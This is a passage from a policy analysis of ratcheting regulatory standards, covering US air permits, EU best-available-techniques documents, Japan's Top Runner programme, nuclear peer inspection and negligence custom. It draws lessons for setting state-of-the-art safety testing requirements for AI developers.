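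In the economic models, a required level falls because the companies' own performance falls. Here, the government lowered the requirement even though almost every plant was already performing at the higher level. A non-regression rule for AI would therefore have to bind the regulator as well as the developers. EPA lowered the requirement only to the 2012 level. Going below that would have been much harder legally, because the 12 percent minimum applies regardless of cost, while the 2024 tightening rested only on the agency's judgement of what was necessary.

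An AI regulator would find it harder to justify the same reasoning, because EPA could quantify the remaining cancer risk, but nobody can say with similar confidence how much risk remains after a developer has run last year's hacking tests.

### Permits that can tighten the next permit

Large new plants, and old ones undergoing major changes, also need a permit before construction. State or local officials set the limits for each plant, using a rule that depends on local air quality.

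Where the air meets national quality standards, a plant needs the "best available control technology". The U.S. Code defines this as the greatest reduction in emissions that officials find achievable for that plant after weighing energy, environmental and economic effects. The requirement may never be looser than the national limits. Where the air fails those standards, the plant must reach the "lowest achievable emission rate". Under *42 U.S.C. § 7501*, this is the stricter of two limits: the strictest in any state's plan for such plants, unless the owner shows that it is unachievable, and the strictest that any such plant achieves in practice.

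Suppose a new cement plant in Ohio gets a permit for 10 units of some pollutant and reliably emits no more than 8. The next company to build a similar plant in a polluted area has to meet 8. If that plant manages 7, the one after it has to meet 7. The two older plants keep their original permits. The standard tightens without national rulemaking, and each step takes only as long as building a plant.

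At first, the best available control technology rule let states give each factor whatever weight they liked, and an applicant could avoid a stricter control by showing that it would lead to job losses in a region with high unemployment (Popp 2001, *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*). In 1987 EPA told applicants to start from the most stringent control available. They could move to the next one down only after showing that the first was technically or economically infeasible. In the example, a company building in a clean area would now have to start from 7 and explain why it couldn't reach that level.

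For this to work, officials in Texas have to know what a plant in Ohio has achieved. EPA therefore runs a public database of past permits, described in EPA's *RACT/BACT/LAER Clearinghouse (RBLC)*. Anyone can search it by pollutant, process or control method and download up to 72 details per permit. These include whether anyone has confirmed that the plant was built as permitted, which matters because a strict permit for an unbuilt plant doesn't show that its limit can be met. Congress has required state and local agencies since 1990 to submit every decision under the lowest-rate rule (EPA, 2020).

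The clearinghouse is a working precedent for the register of state-of-the-art measures that Eder and colleagues want the AI Office to keep. It also keeps old achievements on record, so an industry can't easily claim that a level reached ten years ago was never possible. But a database can also lead applicants to copy past limits instead of improving on them. If the last five permits all allowed 10 units, a sixth applicant will probably ask for 10 as well, and a busy official may have no reason to refuse. The AI Office also could not publish as much about weapons-related tests as EPA can about pollution permits, which can be public in nearly every detail.

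### Europe's reference documents

The European Union sets limits for large industrial plants by negotiation. Its Industrial Emissions Directive relies on "best available techniques", a term that covers a plant's equipment and how companies design and run the plant. A technique counts as available if it exists at a scale the industry can use under economically and technically viable conditions. Cost is therefore part of the definition, which American judges would not allow for the 12 percent minimum.

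For each industry, a bureau of the European Commission in Seville drafts a reference document with a working group of national officials, companies and environmental organisations. Plant operators fill in questionnaires about their equipment and emissions. The group uses the answers to decide which techniques are best and what range of emissions to expect from a plant that uses them. After a vote by the member states, the Commission adopts the main conclusions as a binding decision, and existing plants get four years to comply. National authorities can grant exceptions where a plant's location or technical features would make the cost disproportionate.

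The ranges left authorities room to choose, and they mostly chose the lenient end. If the best techniques led to emissions of 2 to 8 milligrams, for example, a permit for 8 was lawful. A 2024 reform of the directive requires authorities to set the strictest limit within the range that the plant can achieve, so a plant that could reach 4 would get a limit of about 4. Existing plants come under the new rule only gradually, so its effect on emissions will take years to show.

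Drafting these documents takes years. The Commission began to revise the one for large combustion plants in 2011, adopted binding conclusions in 2017 and gave existing plants until 2021 to comply. By then, much of the data behind the limits was nearly a decade old. This delay is tolerable for boilers because they change slowly, but an AI regulator that took ten years would be prescribing tests for models no longer in use.

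Two features of the system would carry over better. First, companies supply most of the data, but environmental groups have seats in the working group and help interpret it. The signatories' taskforce under the EU Code could leave that interpretation to companies alone. Second, the 2024 reform set up a centre to look for emerging techniques and lets authorities give extra time to plants that try them. This extra time is close to the grace period for innovators that economic theory supports, and it does not lower the requirement for other plants.

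### Do such rules freeze technology?

In *Reforming Environmental Law* (1985), Ackerman and Stewart made the classic objection that rules based on the best available technology get existing equipment installed but give companies little reason to invent anything better, and may even discourage them. Once a plant has the approved device, its owner earns nothing by cutting pollution further. They also objected that such rules waste money by demanding similar controls from plants with very different costs, and that strict rules for new plants penalise investment. They preferred permits that companies could buy and sell, which would give them a financial reason to avoid each tonne of pollution.

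Later changes in American policy on sulphur dioxide came close to providing a test. Most coal-fired power plants whose construction began after September 1978 had to install a scrubber, a device that cleans exhaust gas, and remove 90% of the sulphur dioxide. Plants burning cleaner coal had to remove only 70%. In 1990 Congress abolished the scrubber requirement and set up a market in emission permits, where trading began in 1995. A plant that removed more sulphur dioxide could then sell the permits it no longer needed.

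Popp compared 180 scrubbers that came into service between 1973 and 1997. The table sorts them by the rule in force and the share of sulphur dioxide they removed.

| Federal rule for the plant | Scrubbers | Removed less than 90% | Removed exactly 90% | Removed more than 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (construction began before August 1971) | 33 | 20 | 2 | 11 |
| First national standards, from 1971 | 80 | 44 | 23 | 13 |
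| Scrubber requirement, from 1978 | 41 | 16 | 18 | 7 |
| Permit market, from 1990 | 26 | 1 | 3 | 22 |

Under the scrubber requirement, the largest group of plants removed exactly 90% of their sulfur dioxide, much as the envelope stuffers stopped at 29 letters. Of the 16 plants that removed less, 14 burned coal clean enough for the 70% rule. One in six removed more than 90%, compared with one in three of the plants that had faced no federal rule. Once plants could earn money by exceeding 90%, nearly all did.

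Popp then tested whether scrubbers worked better if they were installed when the stock of patented knowledge was larger. Popp measured that stock for each year by adding up the American patents on sulphur dioxide control, giving less weight to old ones and to those too recent to have spread. The calculation allowed for the rules each plant faced, the price of low-sulphur coal and the sulphur content of the coal the plant was designed to burn. Before 1990, a typical year's patents raised the share of pollution removed by 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points after four years, which is practically nothing. In the 1990s, a year's patents raised it by 1.58 points.

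Before 1990, inventors obtained slightly more patents a year than in the decade that followed, but because the rule directed research towards complying more cheaply, their inventions made scrubbers cheaper to run. After four years, an average patent from before 1990 saved about $4,000 a year per scrubber, out of running costs of about $3 million. Over the lifetime of the industry's scrubbers, this came to about $6 million, roughly four times what companies typically spent on research per patent.

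This supports Ackerman and Stewart on the frontier, though less firmly than the table suggests. Only 26 scrubbers date from the 1990s, and by then plants could switch to low-sulphur coal instead, so the plants that still chose scrubbers may have been those with the most to gain from very good ones. More importantly for AI, the 90% requirement was a fixed standard. EPA was supposed to review such standards every four years, but the requirement stayed at 90% until Congress repealed it. Popp mentions the ratchet effect as a possible further deterrent to invention, but did not investigate it. The study is therefore good evidence that a fixed standard can stall progress, but much weaker evidence about the effects of a requirement that follows the best plant.

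Other patent research suggests that strict rules can encourage invention. Yeh, Rubin and colleagues (2005), in *Technology Innovations and Experience Curves for Nitrogen Oxides Control Technologies*, report that innovations in controlling nitrogen oxides, another power-plant pollutant, appeared in Japan, Germany and the United States only after governments had imposed stringent rules. Popp (2004), in *International Innovation and Diffusion of Air Pollution Control Technologies*, adds that American inventors in this field built on earlier patents from countries that had regulated strictly before the United States did.

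These findings are compatible. A strict requirement creates a market for control equipment, and inventors respond. If someone gains from exceeding the requirement, they make equipment that removes more pollution; otherwise they only make it cheaper. Cheaper equipment can still lead to stricter limits later, because regulators who weigh costs will find more reductions affordable, but someone has to revise the limits.

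Under the EU Code, too, a developer gains more from making a required test cheaper than from making it better. Permit trading is not an obvious remedy, since there is no unit of avoided AI risk to trade. The foreign patents suggest that a jurisdiction or customer that demands more than the rest is a more practical source of progress, because it creates a market for methods that others can later require.

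### Old plants under lenient rules

In 1970 Congress put the strict national standards on new plants because it worried that fitting controls to existing ones would be expensive. This seemed a reasonable compromise, as old plants would eventually close. But it gave their owners a reason to keep them open, because a replacement would have to meet the strict standards. A major renovation could also bring an old plant under the rules for new ones, which discouraged upgrades that might have made it cleaner.

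Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993), in *Differential Environmental Regulation*, examined this effect in 44 American electric utilities between 1969 and 1983. They found that stricter treatment of new plants had led utilities to keep older equipment in use for longer, but did not find that this had significantly raised emissions. In those years, the effect does not seem to have cancelled out the benefit of cleaner new plants.

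A permit that requires best available control technology binds only the plant it covers, so the standard can rise for decades while the average plant barely improves. The 12 percent rule of 1990 partly corrected this problem for toxic pollutants because it also applies to existing plants, though their limits may be looser than those for new ones.

AI models have much shorter lives than power plants, which limits how long a badly tested one can stay in use. The EU Code also requires developers to reopen old assessments when testing methods improve, so its text is stricter on old models than American law was on old power plants. But its exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models rewards developers for staying close to an old design.

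## Japanese appliances and American nuclear plants: marks set by the best performer

Under Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in 1998, the most efficient refrigerator or car on sale becomes the starting point for a target that every manufacturer has to meet. This is closer to the rule "at least the best" than the American pollution limits for existing factories, which are based on the average of the best 12 percent. American nuclear operators have measured themselves against their best plants since 1979, through a private body that they run and pay for. A government regulator also oversees them. Economic studies of the Japanese programme show how manufacturers respond to such a target. The nuclear record is harder to interpret, but it shows how companies can inspect each other and what happens when people think safety requirements have gone too far.

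### How Top Runner sets a target

Japan had efficiency standards for air conditioners and refrigerators from 1979, but they achieved little. *Training in Japan on Top Runner Program for Kazakhstan mission* (2019), a set of lectures from the Energy Conservation Center, Japan (ECCJ), attributes this to the government negotiating the standards with industry and then almost never revising them. After the Kyoto climate agreement, the government wanted targets it could set faster and with less bargaining.

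According to the official brochure, *Top Runner Program* (2015), officials and manufacturers first measure the efficiency of every product on the market in a category. A working group then sets the target at the efficiency of the best product plus the progress it expects engineers to make, and chooses a target year three to ten years away. In that year, each manufacturer's average efficiency in the category, weighted by units shipped, must reach the target.

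Suppose the best television of a certain size uses 125 kilowatt-hours a year and the group expects a further 12% improvement. The target is 110. A manufacturer that sells 60,000 sets using 100 and 40,000 using 140 has an average of 116 and fails. If it persuades 20,000 customers to switch to the more efficient model, its average falls to 108 and it passes without designing anything new. It can also keep selling the inefficient model to people who want it.

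When the working group looks for the best product, it excludes some, including custom-made goods, models that a company sells at a loss to improve its image, and products that use a rare technology with an uncertain future. The last exclusion protects other manufacturers from having to copy something that may never work at scale. So an inventor's first model need not immediately become everyone's target, although the group may still consider the technology when it estimates future progress.

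According to ECCJ, both the working groups and the committee above them include academics and consumer associations. Industry associations join preliminary committees, which work out how to measure a product when no good method exists. Setting a new standard takes about a year and a half, including a public consultation.

If a large manufacturer misses the target badly, the minister can advise it to improve, then publish its name, then issue an order, and then seek a fine of up to 1 million yen, which is less than $10,000. No television maker would redesign its products to avoid such a fine. *Japan's Top Runner Programme* calls the approach "name and shame", and the publicity is probably a stronger penalty than the fine.

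### Planned and achieved gains

Arakawa and Akimoto (2015) report in *Assessment of the Japanese Energy Efficiency Standards Program* that manufacturers had met the standards for every product by 2013. The table compares official forecasts with results, using figures mostly from the brochure and ECCJ's lectures. The first-round result for air conditioners comes from ECCJ (2006).

| Product | Fiscal years | Planned gain | Achieved gain |
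|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerators, first round | 1998–2004 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Refrigerators, second round | 2005–2010 | 21.0% | 43.0% |
| Small air conditioners, first round | 1997–2004 | 66% | 67.8% |
| Small air conditioners, second round | 2005–2010 | 22.4% | 16.3% |
| Petrol cars | 1995–2010 | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Flat-screen televisions | 2008–2012 | 37.0% | 60.6% |

The percentages aren't all comparable. Those for refrigerators and televisions measure the cut in electricity use, while those for cars measure the increase in distance travelled per litre, so a gain of 48.8% means about a third less fuel. According to the brochure, every category did better than expected, but by its own figures small air conditioners did not.

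A refrigerator's official electricity use depends heavily on the test. At the end of the first round, the average refrigerator officially used 290 kilowatt-hours a year. A year later, at the start of the second, the figure was 572, because the government had adopted a new test that was closer to the way people use refrigerators at home. The old test, on which manufacturers had been improving their scores for six years, missed roughly half of the electricity.

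Results at twice the forecast could mean that the programme worked extremely well or that the targets were easy. Petrol cars had gained 22.0% by 2004, which nearly met their 2010 target.

### How much the programme caused

Appliances would have improved somewhat without any targets, so the achieved gains overstate the programme's effect. Arakawa and Akimoto tried to separate that effect from the improvement that would have happened anyway for air conditioners, by comparing how fast electricity use fell in different periods.

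| Period | Yearly improvement |
|---|---|
| 1988–1998, before the programme | 0.9% |
| 1999–2004, first round | 3.4% |
| 2005, between rounds | 0.2% |
| 2006–2010, second round | 2.6% |
| 2010–2013, after the second round | 0.1% |

If electricity use per air conditioner had kept falling at the old rate of 0.9% a year, it would have fallen by about 13% between 1998 and 2013. The rates in the table imply a fall of roughly 25% to 30%, so the programme may account for about half of the improvement. This is a rough estimate for one product, and it assumes that the 1990s trend would have continued without the programme.

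The timing of the improvements is more convincing evidence that the targets had an effect than the total improvement is. Progress was fast when a target was approaching and almost stopped once manufacturers had met it. The slowdown after 2010 was partly technical, because the main components were already close to their limits, but that hardly explains the pause in 2005, just before another five years of rapid improvement. A standard based on the best product rises only when somebody resets it, and manufacturers seem to have treated each target as fixed until then. For air conditioners, the next target took a long time, as the target years of the current round begin only in fiscal 2027, according to METI, the ministry in charge.

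The second round also cost much more than the first. Arakawa and Akimoto found no clear effect of the first standard on prices, but the second raised them by about 19%, or 21,000 yen per air conditioner in 2010. They estimate that the two rounds together save society money, because lower electricity bills outweigh the higher prices. The second round alone costs 26,800 yen per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. An earlier analysis described by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, found net savings for cars, refrigerators and air conditioners but net costs for some other products. It counted every improvement as an effect of the programme, though, so it was probably too generous.

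Households used some of the savings for more comfort. Inoue and Matsumoto (2019) found that electricity use per air conditioner fell, but families used more electricity for cooling and storing food after the programme began.

### Heavier cars and delayed televisions

A large car can't easily travel as far on a litre as a small one, so Japan sets fuel-economy targets that fall in steps as cars get heavier. In an invented example, cars up to 1,200 kilograms must travel 18 kilometres per litre and heavier cars only 16. A 1,150-kilogram car that travels 16.5 kilometres per litre is well below its target. If its manufacturer adds 60 kilograms, the car may travel only 16.3 kilometres per litre, but it now beats the lower target.

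Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, showed that manufacturers made cars heavier to qualify for looser targets. Unusually many models weighed just enough to qualify. In the 2014 version of the paper, they estimated that the rule had made 10% of Japanese cars heavier, by 110 kilograms on average. Heavier cars burn more fuel and are more dangerous to other people on the road, and they roughly estimate the resulting loss at $1 billion a year.

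Weight-based targets have an advantage, since a single target for all cars would be very expensive for some manufacturers and trivial for others. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, the weight-based rule did better than a single target, unless manufacturers could trade surplus fuel economy with each other. Other standards should make allowances only for features that companies can't cheaply change. If AI regulators asked for less testing of models below a certain size, for example, some developers would build models just under that size.

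Television makers responded to Top Runner as the economic theory of the ratchet effect predicts. Amano and Ohashi (2018), in *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change*, followed 854 models sold in Japan between April 2008 and March 2012. The six main manufacturers, which sold 97% of all sets, knew that the government would set the next target in about February 2009, based on the best television then on sale. A manufacturer that released an outstanding model in January would raise the target for itself and everybody else. If it waited until March, it could sell the same model without affecting the target.

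The efficiency of the best new models jumped almost exactly when the government set the target. The jump occurred only among full-HD televisions, which had sharper screens than ordinary ones. Amano and Ohashi point out that few suppliers made full-HD panels, so manufacturers had similar costs. The marginal cost of making a set more efficient varied about five times as much among makers of ordinary televisions as among makers of full-HD ones. A company whose rivals have the same costs gains little by forcing a stricter standard on them.

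A jump alone could have other causes, so Amano and Ohashi also modeled the market and simulated how profits would have changed under different rules. They found that manufacturers generally benefited from keeping the target low, and found no incentive to push it up, even for ordinary televisions, where costs differed more. This is evidence against applying Puller's argument about raising rivals' costs to this market, although the simulations depend on many assumptions about what the companies expected.

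The study also takes technical progress as given. Panel makers were improving their products for phones and other devices anyway, so the evidence shows that manufacturers delayed efficient televisions, but it doesn't show that anyone did less research. The delay still affects the official statistics, because the 60.6% gain for televisions is measured from fiscal 2008, when manufacturers had the strongest reason to hold back their best models. Some of that gain probably comes from televisions they could have sold earlier.

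An AI developer could hide a new test in the same way if it knew when a regulator would next decide what counts as state of the art. This would be harder if the dates were unpredictable or if the regulator also counted methods that nobody has yet used commercially. The Japanese working groups do something similar by including expected progress in the target, so a company cannot fully control it by hiding its best model.

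### How nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, imposed new requirements. Later that year the country's nuclear plant operators founded their own organization, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

The institute sends teams of specialists, including experienced staff from other plants, to each site about every two years. They watch people work, ask how the plant handles faults and compare what they see with the institute's criteria, which describe excellent operation rather than the legal minimum. The plant receives a confidential report and a grade from 1 to 5. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, which embarrasses those at the bottom. A plant that is weak in, say, maintenance can get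 help from one that is good at it. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says the institute also accredits training programmes and analyses accidents and near misses so that other plants can learn from them.

Utility executives make up the board, and an advisory council of 9 to 15 people, mostly from outside the industry, can only advise them. A body like this could easily have given everyone good grades, but according to the NRC, the industry gave the institute enough authority to press individual members to change because it recognised that any one operator's conduct affects all of them. A second meltdown might have led politicians to close every reactor in the country, including the well-run ones.

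Insurance strengthens this common interest. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, all operators contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. If the excess were $5 billion and the country had 100 reactors, the owners would pay $50 million per reactor, however careful they had been. Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, argues that this made the operators each other's insurers, and adds that it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside the institute.

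Devanney also considers the institute's inspectors far more competent than the NRC's, whom the post describes as preoccupied with paperwork. But the institute relied on the NRC when a member would not listen. It had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then pressed the owner's board, which was much more receptive now that the plant was earning nothing, and the company changed its leadership.

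### Whether the inspections made plants safer

American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output around 1980 and about 90% from the early 2000s. Over the same decades, automatic emergency shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year to fewer than one. Output is not a measure of safety, but a plant with frequent faults can't run at 90%, and every unnecessary shutdown strains the equipment.

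No one can say how much of this improvement the institute caused. The NRC changed its requirements for equipment, control rooms and training at about the same time. Operators gained experience with designs that had been new in the 1970s. In the 1990s many states opened their electricity markets, which gave owners a stronger financial reason to avoid shutdowns. Every American nuclear utility joined the institute, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with.

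Researchers could instead study whether plants improved faster after a bad grade than similar plants that had narrowly avoided one. The institute keeps its grades confidential, though, which makes this very difficult for outsiders. Confidentiality probably helps inspectors get honest answers, since staff are more willing to admit mistakes when their answers won't be published. But it also means the public has to trust the industry's account.

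Public oversight did not fully make up for this. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* reports that many observers, including Congress's auditors, had criticised the NRC for noticing too late when a plant was getting worse. The Union started monitoring ten plants itself to see how well owners found and fixed problems, particularly as plants aged and came under pressure to compete.

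Peer inspection coincided with a large improvement and probably contributed to it. The case doesn't show that peer inspection would have worked without the NRC or the shared cost of accidents.

### The complaint that requirements never stop rising

The nuclear industry is also the standard example of safety rules that made a technology too expensive. After inflation, American reactors finished in the 1980s cost several times as much to build as those started in the late 1960s. New requirements were especially expensive when they came during construction, because engineers had to redesign parts that workers had already installed. Delay alone could add large interest costs. A utility that had borrowed $1 billion for a half-built plant at 12% interest would owe about $400 million more after three years.

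Regulation was only one cause of the American nuclear industry's difficulties. The National Academies' *Nuclear Power* (1992) quotes a 1984 assessment for Congress, which listed increasing regulatory requirements among the financial risks, along with uncertain demand for electricity, very high capital costs, operating problems and public opposition. The assessment also noted that enough utilities had built reactors at acceptable cost and run them safely to show that the difficulties could be overcome. Their success suggests that rules alone did not make reactors unaffordable, but some of these utilities finished building before the later requirements arrived, so it doesn't prove that those requirements were cheap to meet.

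Much of the critics' anger is aimed at the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable". It rests on the assumption that even a tiny dose adds a little cancer risk. Since a further reduction is nearly always possible, operators have no fixed dose at which they can stop. The standard can also become stricter as better shielding becomes affordable. Ayres makes the same complaint about factory standards without a safe harbour, and in the nuclear industry a small improvement can cost millions.

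The American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* reports that a presidential order of May 2025 called both the principle and the assumption behind it flawed and told the NRC to reconsider them. Some experts have supported higher dose limits, while others have warned against weakening protection. According to the NRC, the order also gave it 18 months to revise its regulations as a whole. Power Magazine reports that in July 2026 the agency proposed a package of 17 changes, on subjects from emergency planning to where companies may build. A standard that many people think has no upper limit can eventually lose political support, and those who dismantle it may not carefully separate its useful parts from its wasteful ones.

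#### The backfit rule

American law already limited new nuclear requirements. Engineers call a change to an existing plant a backfit. Under section 50.109 of the NRC's regulations, set out in eCFR's *Backfitting*, the agency may normally require a backfit only if it would substantially increase protection of the public and the increase justifies the cost to the plant.

Before deciding, the NRC must consider, among other things, the change in risk to the public, workers' exposure to radiation, the cost of installation and lost production, and whether the added complexity might make a plant less safe. It must also consider whether the change makes sense for plants of different types and ages.

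Suppose the best plant in the country has a new cooling system that lowers the yearly chance of a severe accident from 5 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000. The system costs $20 million, and a severe accident would do $100 billion of damage, so the system prevents $1 million of expected damage a year. For a plant with 30 years left, the benefit is $30 million, and the cost looks justified, provided the NRC considers the increase in protection substantial. For a plant that will close in five years, the benefit is only $5 million, and the NRC couldn't require the change on these grounds.

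The NRC needs no cost-benefit analysis to make a plant comply with existing rules, to ensure "adequate protection" of the public, or to redefine how much protection is adequate. If adequate protection requires a change, the agency must order it. In 1985 the NRC issued a version of the rule that weighed costs against benefits, with an exception for undue risk. Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987) records that a court struck it down for improperly letting the agency consider costs. The agency adopted a revised rule in 1988, under which costs count only for improvements beyond adequate protection (NRC, 1998).

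The analysis does not have to produce a precise number. The NRC justified part of a 2011 rule on emergency planning with the qualitative argument that the rule would reduce the risk of people being exposed to radiation in an accident, though it would not make an accident less likely.

This arrangement combines something like an absolute risk limit, which applies whatever it costs, with further improvements that are required only if their benefits justify them. The EU Code of Practice has no equivalent of the limit. A similar analysis of new requirements would give AI developers some protection against expensive tests that reveal little. But AI risks are much harder to quantify than a reactor's, so a regulator that had to prove a substantial benefit first might never be able to require anything new.

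The rule also makes the regulator justify adding requirements to existing plants but sets no matching test for removing them. This is the opposite of a non-regression rule, so an AI regulator that copied it would need a separate safeguard against relaxing standards too easily.

### What made the rising marks workable

Both industries could measure much of what they wanted to improve, such as electricity use and emergency shutdowns. But the refrigerator test was badly wrong for years, and nuclear inspectors still had to judge things that can't be measured, such as whether staff report their mistakes. In this respect, AI testing is more like running a nuclear plant than testing a refrigerator. Experienced people who watched a developer test its model would learn more than officials who only compared scores.

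Comparisons gave companies a reason to care how they ranked. Japanese shops display labels that rate appliances from one to five stars, and officials tighten the ratings when too many products reach the top. In October 2013, 32% of television models had five stars. Officials then raised the requirement from 155% of the efficiency standard to 246%, and only 2.4% kept them. Because officials could do this without changing the legal target, the label still singled out the best models after most manufacturers had met the law. The labels probably had a modest effect on buyers, since ECCJ reports that nearly 80% of consumers didn't know about them. Nuclear operators compared themselves in private, which was enough to embarrass executives, but the public couldn't check the results.

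Manufacturers also had three to ten years to meet a target, which was enough time to finish one generation of products and design the next. They could accept a target based on a competitor's best model because they did not have to match it at once. AI developers would need some notice too, but a few months seems more realistic for a testing method that others have already published.

Both industries had reasons beyond goodwill to keep up, since the Japanese ministry could name a company that fell behind and the NRC could close a plant. According to a 2026 NRC statement, the agency has more recently adjusted its inspections to match the industry's actual safety performance. That is sensible if performance would stay good with less supervision, but Peach Bottom suggests that it was good partly because of supervision.

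Nuclear operators also had a financial reason to watch each other, since each could have to pay a share of the damage from an accident at another's plant. Japanese manufacturers had no such reason, and AI developers have none today. If one AI company's model caused a disaster, its competitors might face angry customers and stricter laws but would not have to pay a share of the damage. A common liability fund would give each developer a direct interest in how well the others test their models.

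## Courts and professional custom: when common practice defines due care

A court can make AI developers pay for their own accidents, though not for each other's. Under negligence law, anyone who fails to take reasonable care and injures someone as a result has to compensate that person. A judge or jury decides afterwards what reasonable care would have required.

A court can judge whether a company took due care by comparing it with others in the same trade. Under a peer-relative standard, a company that followed common practice has automatically done enough. Alternatively, a court can treat common practice only as evidence and still find that the whole trade was careless. American courts have mostly taken this second approach with ordinary businesses and applied the peer-relative standard to doctors.

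### Tugs without working radios

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. Around midnight on 8 March they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, but the weather was fair and they kept going. A gale rose the next day, and each tug lost one of its three barges.

The weather bureau broadcast forecasts every morning and evening. The morning forecast mentioned increasing winds, and four other tows took shelter that afternoon. The evening forecast predicted worse weather. The masters of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* heard neither, because the only radios on board were their private sets, which didn't work. The master of the *Montrose* later said he would have taken shelter if he had heard a report like the evening one.

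Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner could argue that it had done what nearly everyone did. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, rejected this defence and held that the tugs were unseaworthy. Judge Learned Hand gave two reasons, one much broader than the other.

The broader reason was that a trade "never may set its own tests". Common practice is usually sensible, but a whole trade can be slow to adopt a useful new device, and some precautions are so important that a company isn't excused for omitting them just because everyone else does. The narrower reason was that there was no custom. Some tugs had radios and some did not, so the court could say that the careful owners were right and the others "too slack".

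Hand's narrower reason brings the law close to "at least the best", because one careful company was enough to show that the others fell short. But Hand did not require companies to copy everything a leader does. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and tugs pulling half a mile of heavy barges had no other way to learn of distant storms. An AI developer that skipped a cheap, proven test used by one rival would be in a similar position to the tug owner. The comparison would be weaker if the test were very expensive or nobody knew whether it worked. Hand's broader reason could also cover a good test that a university has published but no company has adopted.

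Courts still cite the case. In a 1990 dispute involving a blood bank, the Second Circuit considered that it could require more care than the industry's own procedures did if the industry lagged behind what was prudent. Another federal appeals court warned in 1996 that judges need a good reason to find that all boat builders have lagged behind that standard.

That warning is sensible, because judges can be wrong about technical matters. Gibson (2008), in *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care*, describes a 1974 case in which Washington State's highest court held an eye doctor liable for not testing a patient for glaucoma. According to the evidence, eye doctors did not routinely test people under 40, of whom only about one in 25,000 had the disease. Gibson considers this practice perfectly reasonable. A later study suggested that many eye doctors had been testing younger patients, so the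 court may have been misinformed even about the custom it overruled.

Some legal scholars would defer to custom more often. Gibson reports Epstein's argument that people who deal with each other repeatedly and voluntarily have a reason to work out sensible practices, whereas a court knows less and has less to lose by being wrong. The argument works reasonably well for a tug company and the coal merchants who hire it, but it hardly applies to a town that loses its electricity because criminals used an AI model to attack the grid. The town never dealt with the developer and had no part in shaping the developer's customs.

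### Doctors and the change from local to national custom

In medical malpractice cases, a doctor who follows the profession's custom almost never has to pay damages. Courts may refuse to hear evidence about whether the customary treatment works, because the legal question is whether the doctor departed from accepted practice. Where doctors disagree, some states also protect a doctor who follows a "respectable minority" of the profession. In 2008, Gibson found that custom was still the central test, though some courts had loosened this deference. The EU Code's "best practice" means what providers themselves accept as best, so it is closer to the malpractice rule than to Hand's.

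A rule based on custom has to specify whose custom counts. Under the traditional American "locality rule", doctors had to follow the practice of other local doctors. An injured patient also had to find a local doctor willing to testify against a colleague. Many states later replaced local custom with national custom, which let economists test whether doctors change their treatment when they are judged against a different group.

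*The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (Frakes, 2013) compared treatment rates before and after states made this switch, using states that had not switched as a control. The gap between a state's rates and the national rates shrank by 30 to 50 percent for various treatments and diagnostic procedures. For example, if doctors nationally performed an operation on 20 patients in 100, a state where doctors performed it on 30 would fall to between 25 and 27, and a state that started at 10 would rise to between 13 and 15.

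Practice therefore converged, and Frakes found no associated change in patients' health. The convergence is good evidence that a peer-relative standard can change what professionals do. It is also what one would expect from a rule based on typical practice, which draws both unusually careful and unusually careless doctors towards the norm and does not require them to copy the state with the healthiest patients.

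In *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* (2015), Frakes, Frank and Seabury later found a similar pattern at the county level. Surgery rates moved towards the national rate after the switch, and more so in rural counties. *The Impact of National Medical Liability Standards on Local Access* found that surgical specialists became a larger share of doctors in regions that had started below the national average, but their share did not fall in regions that had started above it. That resembles a ratchet, though more surgeons do not necessarily mean better care.

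The legal standard may matter more than the penalty for failing to meet it. Frakes and Jena found signs that doctors respond more to a change in the clinical standard than to reforms such as caps on damages. They suggest that malpractice law may do little to improve the quality of care because it mostly holds doctors to what other doctors already do. If the same is true of AI, raising the fine for a breach would achieve less than raising the standard above common practice.

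### How caution becomes custom

Gibson thinks customary standards of care can keep rising, and that this is often bad. In the example that begins the argument, a doctor examines a swollen lymph node and is nearly sure it is only infected. Reasonable care would be to prescribe antibiotics and see the patient again in a few weeks. But nobody knows exactly how much care a jury will require, and missing a cancer could lead to a ruinous lawsuit. So the doctor also orders an ultrasound, which costs the doctor nothing.

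If enough doctors add an ultrasound, it becomes common practice, and a doctor who leaves it out falls below the standard. A doctor who wants to stay safely above the standard then has to add a biopsy as well. Gibson calls this "doctrinal feedback". It happens only when the legal standard follows practice and people consistently do more than the standard requires.

How far the standard rises depends on how much weight courts give to custom. Suppose ten tests is the sensible number, courts start by requiring ten, and every doctor does one more than required. If courts adopt common practice as the standard, the requirement rises to 11, then 12, then 13, without limit. If they give equal weight to custom and to their own estimate of ten, it rises to 10.5, then 10.75, and never passes 11. With weight w on custom and m extra tests, the requirement settles at m × w/(1 − w) above the sensible number.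 Even a little independent judgement therefore keeps the requirement from rising forever, but it can still leave doctors doing many unnecessary tests. At 90 percent weight on custom, the requirement settles nine tests too high.

Defensive medicine is extra work that doctors do to avoid lawsuits when they don't think the patient needs it. In one survey of six specialties, more than nine in ten doctors said they practised it sometimes or often, and more than six in ten reported unnecessary invasive procedures. Doctors may exaggerate when a survey mentions lawsuits, as Gibson acknowledges, but studies using other methods also found defensive medicine. Fear of lawsuits makes the problem worse, and doctors overestimated their chance of being sued by a factor of three.

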